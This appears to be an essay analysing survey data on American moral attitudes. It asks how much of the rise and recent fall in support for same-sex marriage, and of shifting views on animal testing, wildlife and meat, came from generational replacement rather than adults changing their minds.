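Most moral questions have none of these features. More than half of the items on gender, family, race, sex and civil liberties showed no updating. Views on a few others changed without an obvious reason, including abortion after rape, premarital sex and whether children should learn to obey or to think for themselves. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that having children might change people's views about families. Keskintürk found that a first child had no substantive effect, which is a reason to doubt this, although the questions and countries were different.

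How easily people can talk about an issue may also affect whether adults change their views on it. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024), in *Opinions on Hard-to-Discuss Topics Change More via Cohort Replacement*, examined 56 World Values Survey questions asked in eight countries between 1981 and 2020. They recruited 802 people online to rate how hard most of their compatriots would find each topic to discuss. Abortion, euthanasia and suicide were rated among the hardest in most countries.

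For every question and country, Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey then fitted two models. The first predicted a person's answer from their birth cohort alone, and the second also let each cohort's average change over time. Their measure, *τ* (tau), is the variation the first model explains divided by the variation the second explains. If *τ* is close to 1, cohorts differ but hardly change, so any steady trend comes mainly from replacement. If it is close to 0, nearly all the explained variation comes from change within cohorts.

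Harder topics had higher ratios, with *τ* about 0.15 higher for each standard deviation of difficulty. Difficulty predicted how opinion changed, but did not clearly predict how much it changed overall. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey suggest that beliefs on sensitive subjects may be central to a person's outlook, or that people may hear too little about what others think to reconsider, but they cannot tell from their data which is right. Views on homosexuality fit the pattern imperfectly, with a ratio of about 0.67 in the United States, where views changed considerably within cohorts. Because *τ* compares shares of variation, that figure does not mean that cohort replacement produced two-thirds of the trend.

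By contrast, change within cohorts was most common in views about raising children and in confidence in institutions. In Argentina, for example, confidence in the courts shifted around the time of the trials of the former military dictatorship.

Public attention is probably the hardest of these conditions to create for many issues at once. Kiley and Vaisey point out that attention is limited, so only a few beliefs can change quickly in any one period. A moral view would probably have to be one of those few to spread among existing adults within a few years.

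## What changed American opinion on same-sex marriage?

American support for same-sex marriage rose for about 25 years and has since slipped. When Gallup first asked in 1996, 27% of adults thought the law should recognise such marriages as valid. Support reached 71% in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 65% in May 2026, according to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026). The rise was uneven, with support at 42% in May 2004, 40% five years later and 60% by May 2015 (Gallup, 2026). Single polls can mislead, since three in 2005 gave 28%, 39% and 37%.

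Even so, support rose far faster than the average attitude in Rosenfeld's comparison, which moved by about a third of a percentage point a year.

### Replacement and changed minds, period by period

Baunach (2011) attributed about a third of the rise in support for same-sex marriage between 1988 and 2006 to younger generations replacing older ones, and two-thirds to people changing their minds (*Decomposing Trends in Attitudes Toward Gay Marriage, 1988–2006*).

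Kranjac and Wagmiller looked further back with an older question, which asks whether sexual relations between two adults of the same sex are wrong. They counted only the most accepting answer, "not wrong at all", which is a good guide to views on marriage. In 2006, 84% of the people who gave that answer thought same-sex marriage should be legal, compared with 13% of those who answered "always wrong".

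Acceptance rose from 11.8% in 1973 to 58.3% in 2018. (The text of the study gives the total rise as 37.0 points, but these percentages and the study's own table put it at about 47.) Linear decomposition splits the rise as follows, in percentage points:

| Period | Observed rise | Change within cohorts | Cohort replacement | Within cohorts, per year | Replacement, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
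| 1973–1991 | 3.5 | −4.6 | +4.8 | −0.26 | +0.27 |
| 1991–2002 | 16.9 | +9.6 | +4.9 | +0.87 | +0.45 |
| 2002–2018 | 26.6 | +21.0 | +8.2 | +1.31 | +0.51 |
| 1973–2018 | 47.0 | +27.2 | +17.4 | +0.60 | +0.39 |

Cohort replacement never raised support for same-sex marriage by much more than half a point a year. Even at its fastest rate, replacement alone would have needed about 90 years to produce the 47-point rise. Change within cohorts went from slightly negative to 1.31 points a year, and this increase accounts for almost nine-tenths of the acceleration between the first period and the last.

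Kranjac and Wagmiller see the "initial seeds of change" in the figures for 1973 to 1991, with more tolerant cohorts arriving while existing cohorts became less tolerant. But linear decomposition leaves out age, and the figures would look almost the same if every generation became slightly less accepting as it aged. Cohort replacement may therefore have produced no lasting change in those years.

The later periods are easier to interpret. Acceptance within cohorts began to rise after 1991. If the effect of ageing stayed the same, the whole change in the trend, from −0.26 to +1.31 points a year, must have come from a period effect.

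Nearly half of the contribution of cohort replacement was associated with other differences between older and newer cohorts, such as more schooling and less churchgoing. When Kranjac and Wagmiller adjusted for changes in education, religious attendance, political views, race, region and family structure, the estimated contribution of replacement for 1973–2018 fell by 46%, while the estimate for change within cohorts barely changed.

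More recent data confirm how much opinion changed among existing adults. Religion Unplugged's *There's A Backlash Against Same-Sex Marriage Among Growing Group Of Christians* reports that support for same-sex marriage in the General Social Survey rose from 31% to 68% between 2004 and 2018, and estimates that at least 30% of the country changed its mind. That estimate is plausible, because generational replacement at half a point a year would have supplied about 7 of the 37 points.

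Other views on sex did not change in this way. Downey's *Sexual morality* separated cohort and period effects on four General Social Survey questions up to 2024. Opposition to premarital sex fell from about 47% to 20%, mostly because of differences between cohorts, with a period effect of only about 8 points. Disapproval of extramarital sex hardly changed. The period effect was by far the largest for views on same-sex relations. A general loosening of sexual morals therefore can't explain the trend, and the cause must be something more specific to gay people.

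Kranjac and Wagmiller cite research that found that new cohorts were more tolerant and old ones grew more tolerant in both Canada and the United States between 1981 and 2000. The research did not measure how much each contributed to the overall change.

### Friends and relatives who came out

In Newsweek polls that Rosenfeld analysed, the share of Americans who said they had a gay or lesbian friend or acquaintance rose from 22.6% in 1985 to 67.0% in 2008. AIDS was one reason for the rise, because it pushed gay men to organise politically, which required them to come out.

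Personal contact tends to reduce prejudice, and it seems to work especially well when people get to know each other before learning that they belong to different groups. That often happens with sexual orientation and rarely with race. Rosenfeld estimated that a person with a 35% chance of supporting same-sex marriage would have a 53% chance if they had a gay friend or acquaintance, after allowing for age, party, region, education and other characteristics. However, gay people may prefer to come out to friends who already seem sympathetic, so some of this difference may reflect sympathy that was already there.

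Interviewing the same people repeatedly gives a better test. *Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage* (Lee and Mutz, 2018) used a panel of 1,378 Americans who were asked in 2008, 2014 and 2016 whether they supported marriage for same-sex couples, only civil unions or similar partnerships, or neither. The analysis compared each person's answers with their own earlier ones, which removes the influence of anything fixed about them, such as their upbringing.

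Support for full marriage rights rose by 13 points in the panel. A panel gains no new 18-year-olds, so replacement can't have contributed to the rise. Support in the General Social Survey rose by 20 points over the same years. The surveys asked different questions, so the comparison is rough, but it again suggests that about two-thirds of the change came from people changing their minds.

Contact with gay people had the largest effect of the causes that Lee and Mutz tested. When someone went from having no gay friend or relative to having one, their probability of supporting full marriage rights rose by more than 20 percentage points. But the share of the panel with a gay friend or relative rose only from 64.0% to 71.3%. A 20-point effect on an extra 7% of people raises average support by about 1.5 points.

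Religion and education made smaller contributions. The predicted probability of support was 18.9% for a person attending services more than once a week and 53.3% for the same person not attending at all, but few people's attendance changed that much. Support also rose among people who stopped calling themselves born-again Christians and among the roughly 10% who gained an educational qualification. Contact, religion and education together accounted for about 4 of the 13 points.

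Changing views could also have led to more contact, for example if people came out to friends who had become more accepting. Lee and Mutz allowed for this in a further analysis and still found that contact affected opinion.

Contact probably mattered more before 2008, when it was spreading faster. If it had the same 20-point effect then, the 44-point rise in contact in Newsweek's polls would have increased support for same-sex marriage by about 9 points, a third of the 27-point rise in support between 1988 and 2008. This estimate is rough because the effect may have been different in earlier decades.

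The share of Americans with a gay friend or acquaintance passed 50% around 1995, but support for same-sex marriage did not reach 50% until about 2012. Rosenfeld concludes that if contact with gay people changed opinion, its influence spread gradually.

### Reframing, political leaders and the law

The causes Lee and Mutz name leave about 9 of the 13 points unexplained. Their method counts anything that moved everyone equally as an effect of the passage of time, so it could not identify the effect of a nationwide change in the debate.

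One such change was in how people argued about the issue. In the early 1990s, opponents mostly treated same-sex marriage as a question of religion and morality. Supporters increasingly presented it as a question of civil rights, and later of love and commitment. Kranjac and Wagmiller cite experiments in which people became more accepting after reading or hearing arguments that gay rights need not be a religious issue. A believer could then keep a religious objection and still accept a change in civil law. Public opinion shifted at a time that fits this explanation, but nobody has measured how much of the shift the new arguments caused.

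Campaign spending is an unlikely cause. Focus on the Family, a conservative Christian group that opposed gay rights, averaged more than $150 million a year in income between 1990 and 2010. The combined annual income of the five largest national gay rights groups did not reach $50 million until 2008.

Rosenfeld suggests that personal examples persuaded people more than money did, and points to Massachusetts. After the state's highest court ruled in 2003 that same-sex couples could marry, the governor and the Catholic Church backed a constitutional amendment to reverse the ruling. Supporters of same-sex marriage introduced legislators to married same-sex couples in their own districts, some of whom were the first openly gay people those legislators had talked to. The amendment failed. This is one case, and support was also rising nationally at the time.

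Political leaders may have influenced opinion much faster. The share of Americans who called same-sex relations "always wrong" fell from 77.4% in 1991 to 66.1% in 1993. Between those surveys, Bill Clinton ran for president, promised to end the ban on gay people in the military and spoke of gay people as part of a common America when accepting the Democratic nomination. Rosenfeld argues that people rely on leaders' opinions when they have no experience of their own, and that leaders had been almost uniformly hostile until then.

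The evidence is mainly that the shift in opinion coincided with Clinton's campaign, and Rosenfeld accepts that this does not prove the campaign caused it. Acceptance kept rising even after Clinton signed the Defense of Marriage Act, which denied federal recognition to same-sex marriages, so if Clinton did start the change, it soon stopped depending on the president's position.

Barack Obama's influence is even less clear. Lee and Mutz found no sign that Democrats or African Americans moved more than others as Obama came to support same-sex marriage, or that Catholics moved more because of Pope Francis's softer tone. Republicans moved further than Democrats between 2008 and 2016, though Democrats had less room to move because their support was already higher. Religion Unplugged suggests that Obama was following public opinion when he changed his stance in 2012.

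Legalisation could change minds by making same-sex marriage seem normal, but acceptance was already rising before any state allowed it. In Kranjac and Wagmiller's data, acceptance of same-sex relations rose within cohorts by almost a point a year in 1991–2002. Change within cohorts was fastest in the period when states began to legalise same-sex marriage, and acceptance rose from 49.3% in 2014, before the Supreme Court's ruling, to 58.3% in 2018, after it.

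Comparisons between states are inconclusive. Kranjac and Wagmiller cite one study in which people in states that legalised same-sex marriage were more likely to become supportive, and another in which national legalisation increased anti-gay feeling in some states that had not passed their own laws. Lee and Mutz found no extra shift in opinion in states that had recently legalised it.

The evidence is strongest for contact, but contact explains only part of the rise in support. Reframing and leaders' statements better fit the size and speed of the remaining change, but they reached the whole country at once, so researchers have no unaffected group for comparison.

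### The fall in support since 2022

Most of the decline since 2022 has been among Republicans. In Gallup's polls, their support fell from 55% in 2021 and 2022 to 37% in 2026. Support among independents fell by 6 points to 67%, and among Democrats it was 87% in both 2022 and 2026.

Generational replacement can't explain the 18-point fall in Republican support over four years. It could have lowered support by about 7 points at most, and it probably raised support, because younger adults are more supportive than older ones.

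People join and leave the Republican Party, however. If supporters of same-sex marriage left and opponents joined, support among Republicans would fall without anyone changing their mind. In Lee and Mutz's panel, people's party and their views on same-sex marriage did tend to change together. But switching parties would not change the national average, and national support fell by 6 points. Republicans make up about three in ten adults, so an 18-point fall among them would lower national support by about 5 points. Most of the fall therefore seems to come from people changing their minds.

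The size of the Republican decline is uncertain. Gallup interviewed only 1,001 people in 2026, of whom perhaps 300 were Republicans, so the Republican figure has a margin of error of about 7 points. PRRI's *Mapping Support for LGBTQ Rights Across the 50 States* (2026), based on 22,111 online interviews from 2025, also found a national decline, from 69% in 2022 to 65%. But it found that 49% of Republicans still supported same-sex marriage, compared with 50% in 2024 in PRRI's *LGBTQ Rights Across All 50 States* (2025).

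PRRI did find that Republican support for laws protecting gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender people from discrimination fell from 66% in 2022 to 56% in 2025. So the two pollsters agree that many Republicans have turned against gay rights since 2022, but disagree on how far this extends to marriage.

Gallup notes that Republican support for same-sex marriage fell as conservative leaders campaigned against diversity programmes. In Axios' *Republican support for marriage equality, LGBTQ+ rights sinks* (2026), the Gallup editor Jeffrey Jones suggests that the 2024 presidential campaign could also have contributed. The campaign can't have started the decline, because Gallup's *U.S. Same-Sex Marriage Support Holds at 71% High* shows that Republican support was already down to 49% in May 2023.

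Moral approval of same-sex relations fell before support for same-sex marriage did. Between May 2022 and May 2023, the share of all Americans who considered gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable fell from 71% to 64%, while support for same-sex marriage stayed at 71%. Some people may have come to disapprove of same-sex relations before they reconsidered whether same-sex marriage should be legal.

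Legalisation may have helped to raise support, but support later fell even though same-sex marriage remained legal nationwide. The Supreme Court declined in 2025 to reconsider its 2015 ruling.

Republican support fell back to its 2015 level while Democratic support held steady, which counts against the settled dispositions model. If people were only drifting back towards the views of their youth, as that model suggests, support should have fallen among older Democrats too, since most of them also grew up when opposition was the norm. A better explanation is that adults' new views can last for years but remain open to influence from the people and leaders around them.

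Individual opinions were unstable even before 2022. Between 16% and 29% of Lee and Mutz's panel changed their answer from one interview to the next, mostly towards greater support. Pacific Standard's *Gay Marriage* describes another panel in which 28% of the people who seemed to accept same-sex marriage in 2006 later agreed with a more restrictive definition. Some of these reversals were probably random variation in people's answers.

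### Support among younger and older adults

Gallup and PRRI also give different pictures of support by age. The figures for 2025 come from Gallup (2025) and PRRI:

| Survey | Youngest group | Next | Next | Oldest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | 79% (18–34) | 69% (35–54) | | 60% (55 and over) |
| Gallup, 2026 | 78% (18–34) | 70% (35–54) | | 52% (55 and over) |
| PRRI, 2015 | 71% (18–29) | 56% (30–49) | 48% (50–64) | 41% (65 and over) |
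| PRRI, 2025 | 67% (18–29) | 68% (30–49) | 63% (50–64) | 61% (65 and over) |

In Gallup's polls, the decline between 2025 and 2026 was entirely among people aged 55 and over. But each age group contains only a few hundred people, so an 8-point change in one year could be partly chance. In PRRI's much larger sample, which is better evidence about age, the gap between the youngest and oldest groups shrank from 30 points in 2015 to 6 in 2025.

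Older people accounted for most of the change. Americans aged 65 and over in 2025 had been 55 and over in 2015, when support in their age groups was between 41% and 48%. By 2025 it was 61%. More opponents than supporters may have died in those ten years, but deaths are unlikely to explain most of a rise of at least 13 points, so many people must have changed their minds in their late fifties or later.

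People who were 18 to 29 in 2025 grew up while same-sex marriage was becoming legal, but they were slightly less supportive of it than people of that age had been in 2015. Support rose from 80% to 87% among young Democrats, hardly changed among young Republicans and fell from 75% to 64% among young independents. One in five people in this age group identifies as LGBTQ, so most of the others probably know someone who does. If so, such contact has not been enough to keep support rising.

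Other research points the same way, though critics dispute it. The working paper *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V. Increase in bias from 2021-2024* cites a 64% fall in Americans' implicit anti-gay bias (automatic negative reactions) between 2007 and 2020. The psychologists Tessa Charlesworth and Eli Finkel found that anti-gay bias rose by around 10% between 2021 and 2024. A rise of that size from the 2020 level would still leave implicit bias at about two-fifths of its 2007 level.

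The increase in anti-gay bias was largest among people under 25, according to QNotes, and appeared among liberals as well as conservatives. Charlesworth and Finkel doubt that it is a side effect of hostility to transgender people, because increases in anti-trans bias did not predict later increases in anti-gay bias. UnHerd (2026) calls their use of the data misleading. In *Have Young Americans Turned Against Gay Rights*, Cox, Grace and Shields (2026) accept that young men have become notably less supportive, but reject the two usual explanations, that young men have become more religious or more conservative.

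Because the age gap has narrowed, generational replacement now raises support more slowly. If new adults are 26 points more supportive than the people who die, as Gallup's 2026 figures suggest, replacement raises average support by about 0.4 points a year. If the gap is 6 points, as PRRI found, replacement adds only about 0.1 points a year. At that rate, it would take about 60 years to recover the 6 points that support has lost in Gallup's polls since 2022.

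## What has changed attitudes to animals?

American opinion has turned against one use of animals this century and has hardly moved on others. Every year since 2001, Gallup has asked a new sample of adults whether various practices are morally acceptable or morally wrong. Three of them involve animals, and the table gives the percentage who answered "morally acceptable":

| Practice | 2001 | 2017 | 2025 | 2026 |
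|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical testing on animals | 65% | 51% | 47% | 45% |
| Buying and wearing fur | 60% | 57% | 61% | 57% |
| Cloning animals | 31% | 32% | 34% | 27% |

The figures for 2001 and 2017 come from Gallup (2017), and those for 2025 come from Baptist Standard's *Gallup poll reveals Americans' views on moral issues* (2025). The 2026 figure for testing comes from The Washington Times (2026), and the other two 2026 figures come from Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors*.

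Acceptance of animal testing fell by 20 points in 25 years, or 0.8 points a year. That is more than twice the pace of the average attitude in Rosenfeld's comparison, but about half the pace at which support for same-sex marriage rose. In 2026, 48% of adults called animal testing wrong, the first time more had called it wrong than acceptable, according to *Public Opinion Reaches a Tipping Point on Animal Testing* by NAVS, which campaigns against animal experiments. The 20-point fall over a long series of polls is too large to be chance, but the 3-point lead in 2026 could be, since that poll had a margin of error of 4 points (Gallup, 2026).

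Acceptance of fur has stayed close to 60% throughout, and more Americans now accept fur than accept medical testing on animals. If concern for animals had grown generally, acceptance of fur should have fallen too, and probably further, because medical research is easier to justify. Fur may have kept its support because Gallup asks about buying and wearing it, which sounds like a private decision. In Gallup's *Trends in U.S. Adults' Acceptance of Moral and Values Behaviors*, Frank Newport links growing tolerance of divorce and premarital sex to a norm of personal choice, and the same norm may keep fur acceptable.

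In 2004, young adults' views on fur were similar to everyone else's. By 2025, Gallup reports, they were the age group most accepting of it, so the replacement of older generations by younger ones may now be raising acceptance slightly.

Views on cloning animals were also stable until 2026, when acceptance fell by 7 points in a year, and by 13 points among Democrats. It is too early to tell whether the drop will last. Support for protecting endangered species has been steady and much higher. Vucetich (2025), in *Support for the US Endangered Species Act Is High and Steady*, found that over three decades about 84% of Americans supported the act and about 12% opposed it.

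### How much of the fall could replacement explain?

In May 2004, 62% of American adults accepted medical testing on animals. Kiefer's *Americans Unruffled by Animal Testing* reports 47% acceptance among people aged 18 to 29 and 65% among everyone older. With a gap that wide, acceptance would have fallen over the following years as younger generations replaced older ones, even if nobody had changed their mind.

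Suppose that nobody changed their mind after 2004, and that every later cohort reached adulthood with the same views as the young people in that poll. By 2026, those young people were 40 to 51, so the less accepting group would include everyone aged 18 to 51. These are the people who turned 18 within the previous 34 years. The Census Bureau's figures for 2024 put the share of adults who had turned 18 within 30 years at 50.9%, and another four years bring it to about 57%. Expected acceptance in 2026 is then:

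0.57 × 47% + 0.43 × 65% ≈ 55%

The result barely depends on the exact age shares, since any share between 55% and 60% gives 54% or 55%.

Acceptance actually fell 17 points after 2004, to 45% in 2026. On these assumptions, replacement accounts for about 7 of those points, or roughly two-fifths.

The estimate is rough because the 2004 poll included few young adults. The poll's margin of error was 3 points for all 1,000 respondents, but perhaps only 200 were under 30, which would make the margin for that group about 7 points. Replacement would account for about 4 points of the fall if 54% of young adults had really accepted testing, and about 9 points if only 40% had.

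The remaining 10 points must have come from adults who changed their minds or from later cohorts even less accepting than the young of 2004, and later cohorts could not account for all of them. People who turned 18 after the 2004 poll made up about 38% of adults in 2026. If no one else had changed their mind, acceptance of testing among these newer adults would have to be only about 21% to bring the national figure down to 45%. Even if true national acceptance was 49%, the top of the margin of error, their acceptance would have to be about 32%.

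No figure in Gallup's published age breakdowns is that low. In 2017, 45% of adults under 50 accepted animal testing. If 40% of the people who came of age after 2004 accepted it in 2026, they would account for about 3 of the missing 10 points, and people changing their minds would have to account for the other 7.

There is weak direct evidence that older adults changed their minds. In 2017, 59% of people aged 50 and over accepted animal testing. This age group had been 37 or older in 2004, when 65% of over-30s accepted it. With groups of this size, the 6-point difference could be partly chance.

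Changes by party also suggest that adults reconsidered. Gallup found that Republicans in particular had become less accepting of animal testing, which brought them closer to Democrats. By 2025, fewer than half of either party accepted it, according to Gallup's *Adultery, Cloning Still Seen as Most Immoral Behaviors* (2025). The gap between the parties was 8 points in 2026, compared with 23 points on fur. Some of the narrowing may be due to people switching parties.

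### Did the young grow out of it?

The calculation assumes that the young people of 2004 kept their views. If people object to animal testing in their twenties and come to accept it later, perhaps when they or their parents need medical treatment, part of the gap between young and old was an age effect. Generational replacement would then have contributed less than 7 points, and people changing their minds would have contributed more than the calculation implies.

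If the gap between age groups came from a constant effect of age, earlier polls should show a similar gap. *Older Americans' Moral Attitudes Changing* (Wilke and Saad, 2013) reports that views on animal testing were "essentially uniform" across age groups in 2001. By 2013, acceptance had fallen by 18 points among people aged 18 to 34 and only slightly among older people. HuffPost's *What If Lab Animals Could Tweet?* (2013) puts acceptance in the younger group at 66% in 2001 and 47% in 2013.

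The 18-to-34-year-olds in the 2013 group were mostly different people from those in the 2001 group, since people aged 18 to 29 in 2013 had been under 18 in 2001. The pattern is therefore what we would expect if new cohorts held different views while older cohorts changed little.

The timing fits less well. Acceptance among 18-to-29-year-olds had already fallen to 47% by 2004, three years after the first poll. Only about a quarter of that age group is replaced in three years, so even if every newcomer had rejected animal testing, acceptance could have fallen only from about 66% to 50%. Either many young adults changed their minds very quickly or at least one of the poll results was wrong.

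Poll results for young people are erratic. PETA's *New Study Shows Growing Opposition to Animal Tests* (2014) used Gallup's data to put opposition among 18-to-29-year-olds at 54% in 2013, up 23 points since 2001. Faunalytics' *Mounting Opposition To Vivisection* summarises another analysis of the same series, which put opposition among people in their teens and twenties at 59% in 2011. Opposition probably did not fall by 5 points in two years and then start rising again. Newport also warns that small samples make trends within age groups hard to measure.

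Later polls give little sign that people aged 18 to 29 in 2004 came to accept animal testing as they grew older. By 2017 they were 31 to 42, and an average of 45% of all adults under 50 accepted it. If 65% of the 31-to-42 group had accepted it, as older people did in 2004, only about a third of the other adults under 50 could have done so. But the effects of age, period and cohort are hard to separate, and events that turned everyone against testing could have hidden a tendency to become more accepting with age.

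In 2025, a majority of people aged 55 and over still accepted animal testing, while a smaller share of young adults did. Gallup found the same age gap within each party, so young people's politics do not fully explain it.

A formal cohort analysis could use every year of Gallup's data instead of one poll's age groups, which would reduce the sampling error. Few researchers have done this for attitudes to animals. George, Slagle and colleagues (2016) noted in *Changes in attitudes toward animals in the United States* that little research tracked concern for animals over time, let alone by cohort.

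### Why acceptance of animal testing fell

Campaigners mostly credit campaigning. Justin Goodman of PETA attributed the trend to people seeing more information about cruelty in laboratories, and the paper that Faunalytics summarises suggests that the internet helped advocacy groups spread this information. This would explain why young people's views changed first. However, PETA also campaigns against fur, and acceptance of fur has not fallen, so campaigning is unlikely to explain the trend on its own.

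A second possibility is that testing has come to seem less necessary. NAVS points to new methods such as computer models and organs-on-chips, small devices in which living human cells imitate an organ. American research and drug agencies have taken a growing interest in these methods. If people think a substitute exists, they can turn against testing without valuing animals any more than before. This explanation fits Kiley and Vaisey's finding that adults updated their views most where the thing they were judging had changed. Fur has good substitutes too, but they were on sale long before 2001, so they could not have caused a new shift in opinion.

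More schooling can't explain the change in attitudes to animals, because Kiefer reported that graduates were more likely than people with a high school education or less to accept both animal testing and fur. Rising education levels should therefore have slowed the fall in acceptance of testing, whereas they helped to raise acceptance of same-sex relations.

Women have consistently been more opposed to animal testing than men. According to PETA's analysis, 52% of women and 30% of men called it wrong in 2013. Differences between countries can be just as large. When Gallup asked the same question in three countries in 2003, most Americans and Canadians found testing acceptable, while most Britons already called it wrong.

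Two polls together suggest that many Americans disapprove of animal testing in general but would allow it for a good enough medical reason. In Ipsos' *Public Release Survey Findings and Methodology* (2026), only 25% of Americans said that biomedical research on animals is never okay, about half the share who had called animal testing morally wrong in Gallup's poll a month earlier, and 63% disagreed with testing medical treatments on humans instead. A pro-research group, Oregon Voices for Biomedical Research, commissioned the Ipsos survey. According to Ipsos' *Most Americans Support Vet-Supervised Animal Research* (2026), the survey's introduction stated that animal research helps people understand diseases and check that medicines are safe, and that it excludes cosmetics testing. Gallup's question included none of this information.

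### Wildlife

Attitudes to wild animals have changed more slowly than attitudes to testing, and probably for different reasons. Researchers at Colorado State University and Ohio State University surveyed 43,949 Americans in 2017 and 2018 and sorted them into four types. Ozbenian and Pfaffko, of the conservation group Defenders of Wildlife, describe them as follows:

- Mutualists (35%) see animals as companions that deserve care and even rights.
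- Traditionalists (28%) see wildlife as a resource for people to manage and use.
- Pluralists (21%) take either view, depending on the situation.
- Distanced people (15%) have little interest in wildlife.

In the 19 western states that had also been surveyed in 2004, the share of traditionalists fell by 5.7 percentage points over 14 years, and the share of mutualists rose by 4.7. The share of mutualists therefore rose by about a third of a point a year, the same rate as the average attitude in Rosenfeld's comparison.

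Generational replacement could have produced a change of that size. About 23% of adults are new after 14 years, so for the share of mutualists to rise by 4.7 points, new adults would have to be about 20 points more likely to be mutualists than the people who died. In 2004, 15.5% of westerners born before 1928 were mutualists, so about 36% of new adults would have had to be mutualists, which is high for those states but possible.

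Replacement can't explain the largest changes, however. Ohio State University's *What do Americans think about wildlife?* reports that traditionalists fell from 28% to 18% of Californians, while their share in North Dakota stayed the same. Even if no new adults in California were traditionalists, replacement alone could have caused that fall only if about 43% of the people who died were traditionalists, compared with 28% of the state as a whole. Some Californians must have changed their minds, or people with different values must have moved in and out.

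Migration probably played a part. The Latino and Asian American populations are growing, and nationally they include twice as many mutualists as traditionalists. Attitudes may also have changed within cohorts. Among westerners born before 1928, the share of traditionalists fell from 42.6% to 36.2%. But the survivors were over 90 by 2018, and deaths alone could have caused this drop.

*Wildlife Value Shift Due To An Unexpected Path* proposes that attitudes changed because people became richer, better educated and more urban, so fewer of them depended on wild animals or had reason to fear them. In this account, people without direct experience of wildlife came to think of animals as having human traits, a tendency that films and other media encouraged. None of this involved deliberate persuasion, although the researchers had expected, or at least hoped, to find that people had been persuaded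 to protect nature.

If this is right, Americans may have become fonder of predators because they no longer met any, whereas attitudes to gay people improved through contact. George and colleagues cite some studies that fit this explanation, which found that hunters and people who live near wolves had become more hostile to them. But the explanation is still a hypothesis, and it does not account for Vucetich's finding that rural and urban Americans did not differ in their support for the Endangered Species Act.

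A longer comparison comes from a survey that Stephen Kellert ran in 1978, in which interviewers asked more than 3,000 Americans how much they liked various animals. George and colleagues put 26 of the same animals to 1,287 people online in 2014. Respondents used a scale from 1 (strongly like) to 7 (strongly dislike). Eight animals had substantially different average scores:

| Animal | 1978 | 2014 | Change |
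|---|---|---|---|
| Bat | 5.35 | 3.95 | More liked |
| Vulture | 4.91 | 3.86 | More liked |
| Shark | 4.82 | 3.90 | More liked |
| Wolf | 3.98 | 3.10 | More liked |
| Rat | 6.26 | 5.55 | More liked |
| Coyote | 4.02 | 3.34 | More liked |
| Raccoon | 2.80 | 3.47 | Less liked |
| Swan | 1.97 | 2.47 | Less liked |

Of the 26 animals, 18 had become more popular since 1978, but the order of preference was almost the same. Dogs were still at the top and mosquitoes and cockroaches at the bottom, the average animal moved by only 2.1 places, and the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.95 (1 would be a perfect match). The average scores are better evidence of change than the correlation, which would be exactly 1 if every animal's score had simply risen by one point.

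Some of that may come from the switch to an online survey, as George and colleagues acknowledge. Ratings rose for many of the most disliked animals and fell for well-liked ones such as swans, horses and trout, which would also happen if people chose extreme answers less often online than in front of an interviewer. But that can't explain the result for wolves and coyotes. They started almost exactly at the midpoint of 4 and became clearly more popular, and by 2014 most Americans liked both.

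### Farmed animals

None of these trends clearly extends to the animals people eat. Kellert's list included salmon and trout but no cattle, pigs or chickens, and Gallup's list has no question on meat or farming.

Moral opposition to eating meat is very rare. In Pew Research Center's *What Do Americans Consider Immoral?* (2026), 96% of adults said that eating meat is morally acceptable or not a moral issue. Evans and Corichi (2026), in *Appendix*, give the full breakdown from that survey, which Pew conducted in May 2025:

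| Age | Morally wrong | Morally acceptable | Not a moral issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 7% | 50% | 43% |
| 30–49 | 4% | 42% | 53% |
| 50–64 | 2% | 39% | 58% |
| 65 and over | 2% | 36% | 61% |
| All adults | 4% | 41% | 54% |

Fewer people condemned eating meat than condemned contraception (8%) or in vitro fertilisation (9%). Opposition to eating meat was low in every group, even among Democrats (6%) and atheists (8%).

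Young adults were more likely than older people to see eating meat as a moral question, but most of those who did thought it acceptable. Young adults were also 5 percentage points more likely than people over 65 to call it wrong. With a gap that small, generational replacement would add less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to opposition.

The age gap on animals may exist simply because young adults are readier to choose "morally wrong" for things that most people accept, rather than because views on animals have changed. In Pew's surveys, young adults were also more likely than the over-65s to call contraception (13% against 5%), in vitro fertilisation (14% against 7%) and divorce (28% against 18%) wrong. The age gap on spanking children was much larger, with 35% of young adults and 18% of the over-65s calling it wrong, so generational replacement could change opinion on spanking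 far more.

Many Americans care how farmers and slaughterhouses treat animals. In a YouGov poll on the ethics of eating animals, 53% said that humane slaughter is very important to whether eating an animal is moral. Respondents also distinguished sharply between animals Americans commonly eat, such as cows and chickens, and animals they keep as pets or consider intelligent. Vegetarians most often gave health as the main reason for their diet, so a rise in vegetarianism would not necessarily reflect moral change.

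Whether the wildlife trend will spread to farmed animals is uncertain. Research that George and colleagues cite found that neither income nor education was associated with concern for farmed animals once other differences were taken into account, so even if greater wealth and education make people more sympathetic to wild animals, they may not do the same for livestock. Concern was lower among regular churchgoers and people who grew up in the countryside, and higher among those who favoured economic equality and were tolerant of other social groups.

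### What people buy and vote for

People can consistently accept eating meat and insist on humane treatment. The conflict arises when they shop, because acting on an objection to factory farming means finding out how the animal lived and usually paying more, every week. They can agree with a pollster without doing any of this.

Companies sometimes spare customers this effort, as they have with cage-free eggs. George and colleagues also mention the removal of elephants from the Ringling Brothers circus and SeaWorld's decision to end its orca shows and breeding programme after the documentary *Blackfish*. In each case, customers had to give up very little, much less than they would if a restaurant chain stopped selling chicken.

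Surveys can also overstate how many people will vote for a measure. Before Colorado held a referendum on bringing back wolves, *Public perspectives and media reporting of wolf reintroduction in Colorado* estimated that about 84% of residents would vote in favour. That was at least 13 points higher than in surveys from 1994 and 2001, although differences in how respondents were recruited make the comparison uncertain. The measure passed in November 2020 with about 51% of the vote. The people who answered the survey may have differed from those who voted, and some may have changed their minds during the campaign.

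Even so, the wolves' supporters won, and George and colleagues note that ballot measures to protect wildlife from practices such as trapping have become more common and more successful in recent decades. Unlike a purchase, a vote binds everyone, so a voter who wants trapping to end does not have to worry that others will carry on.

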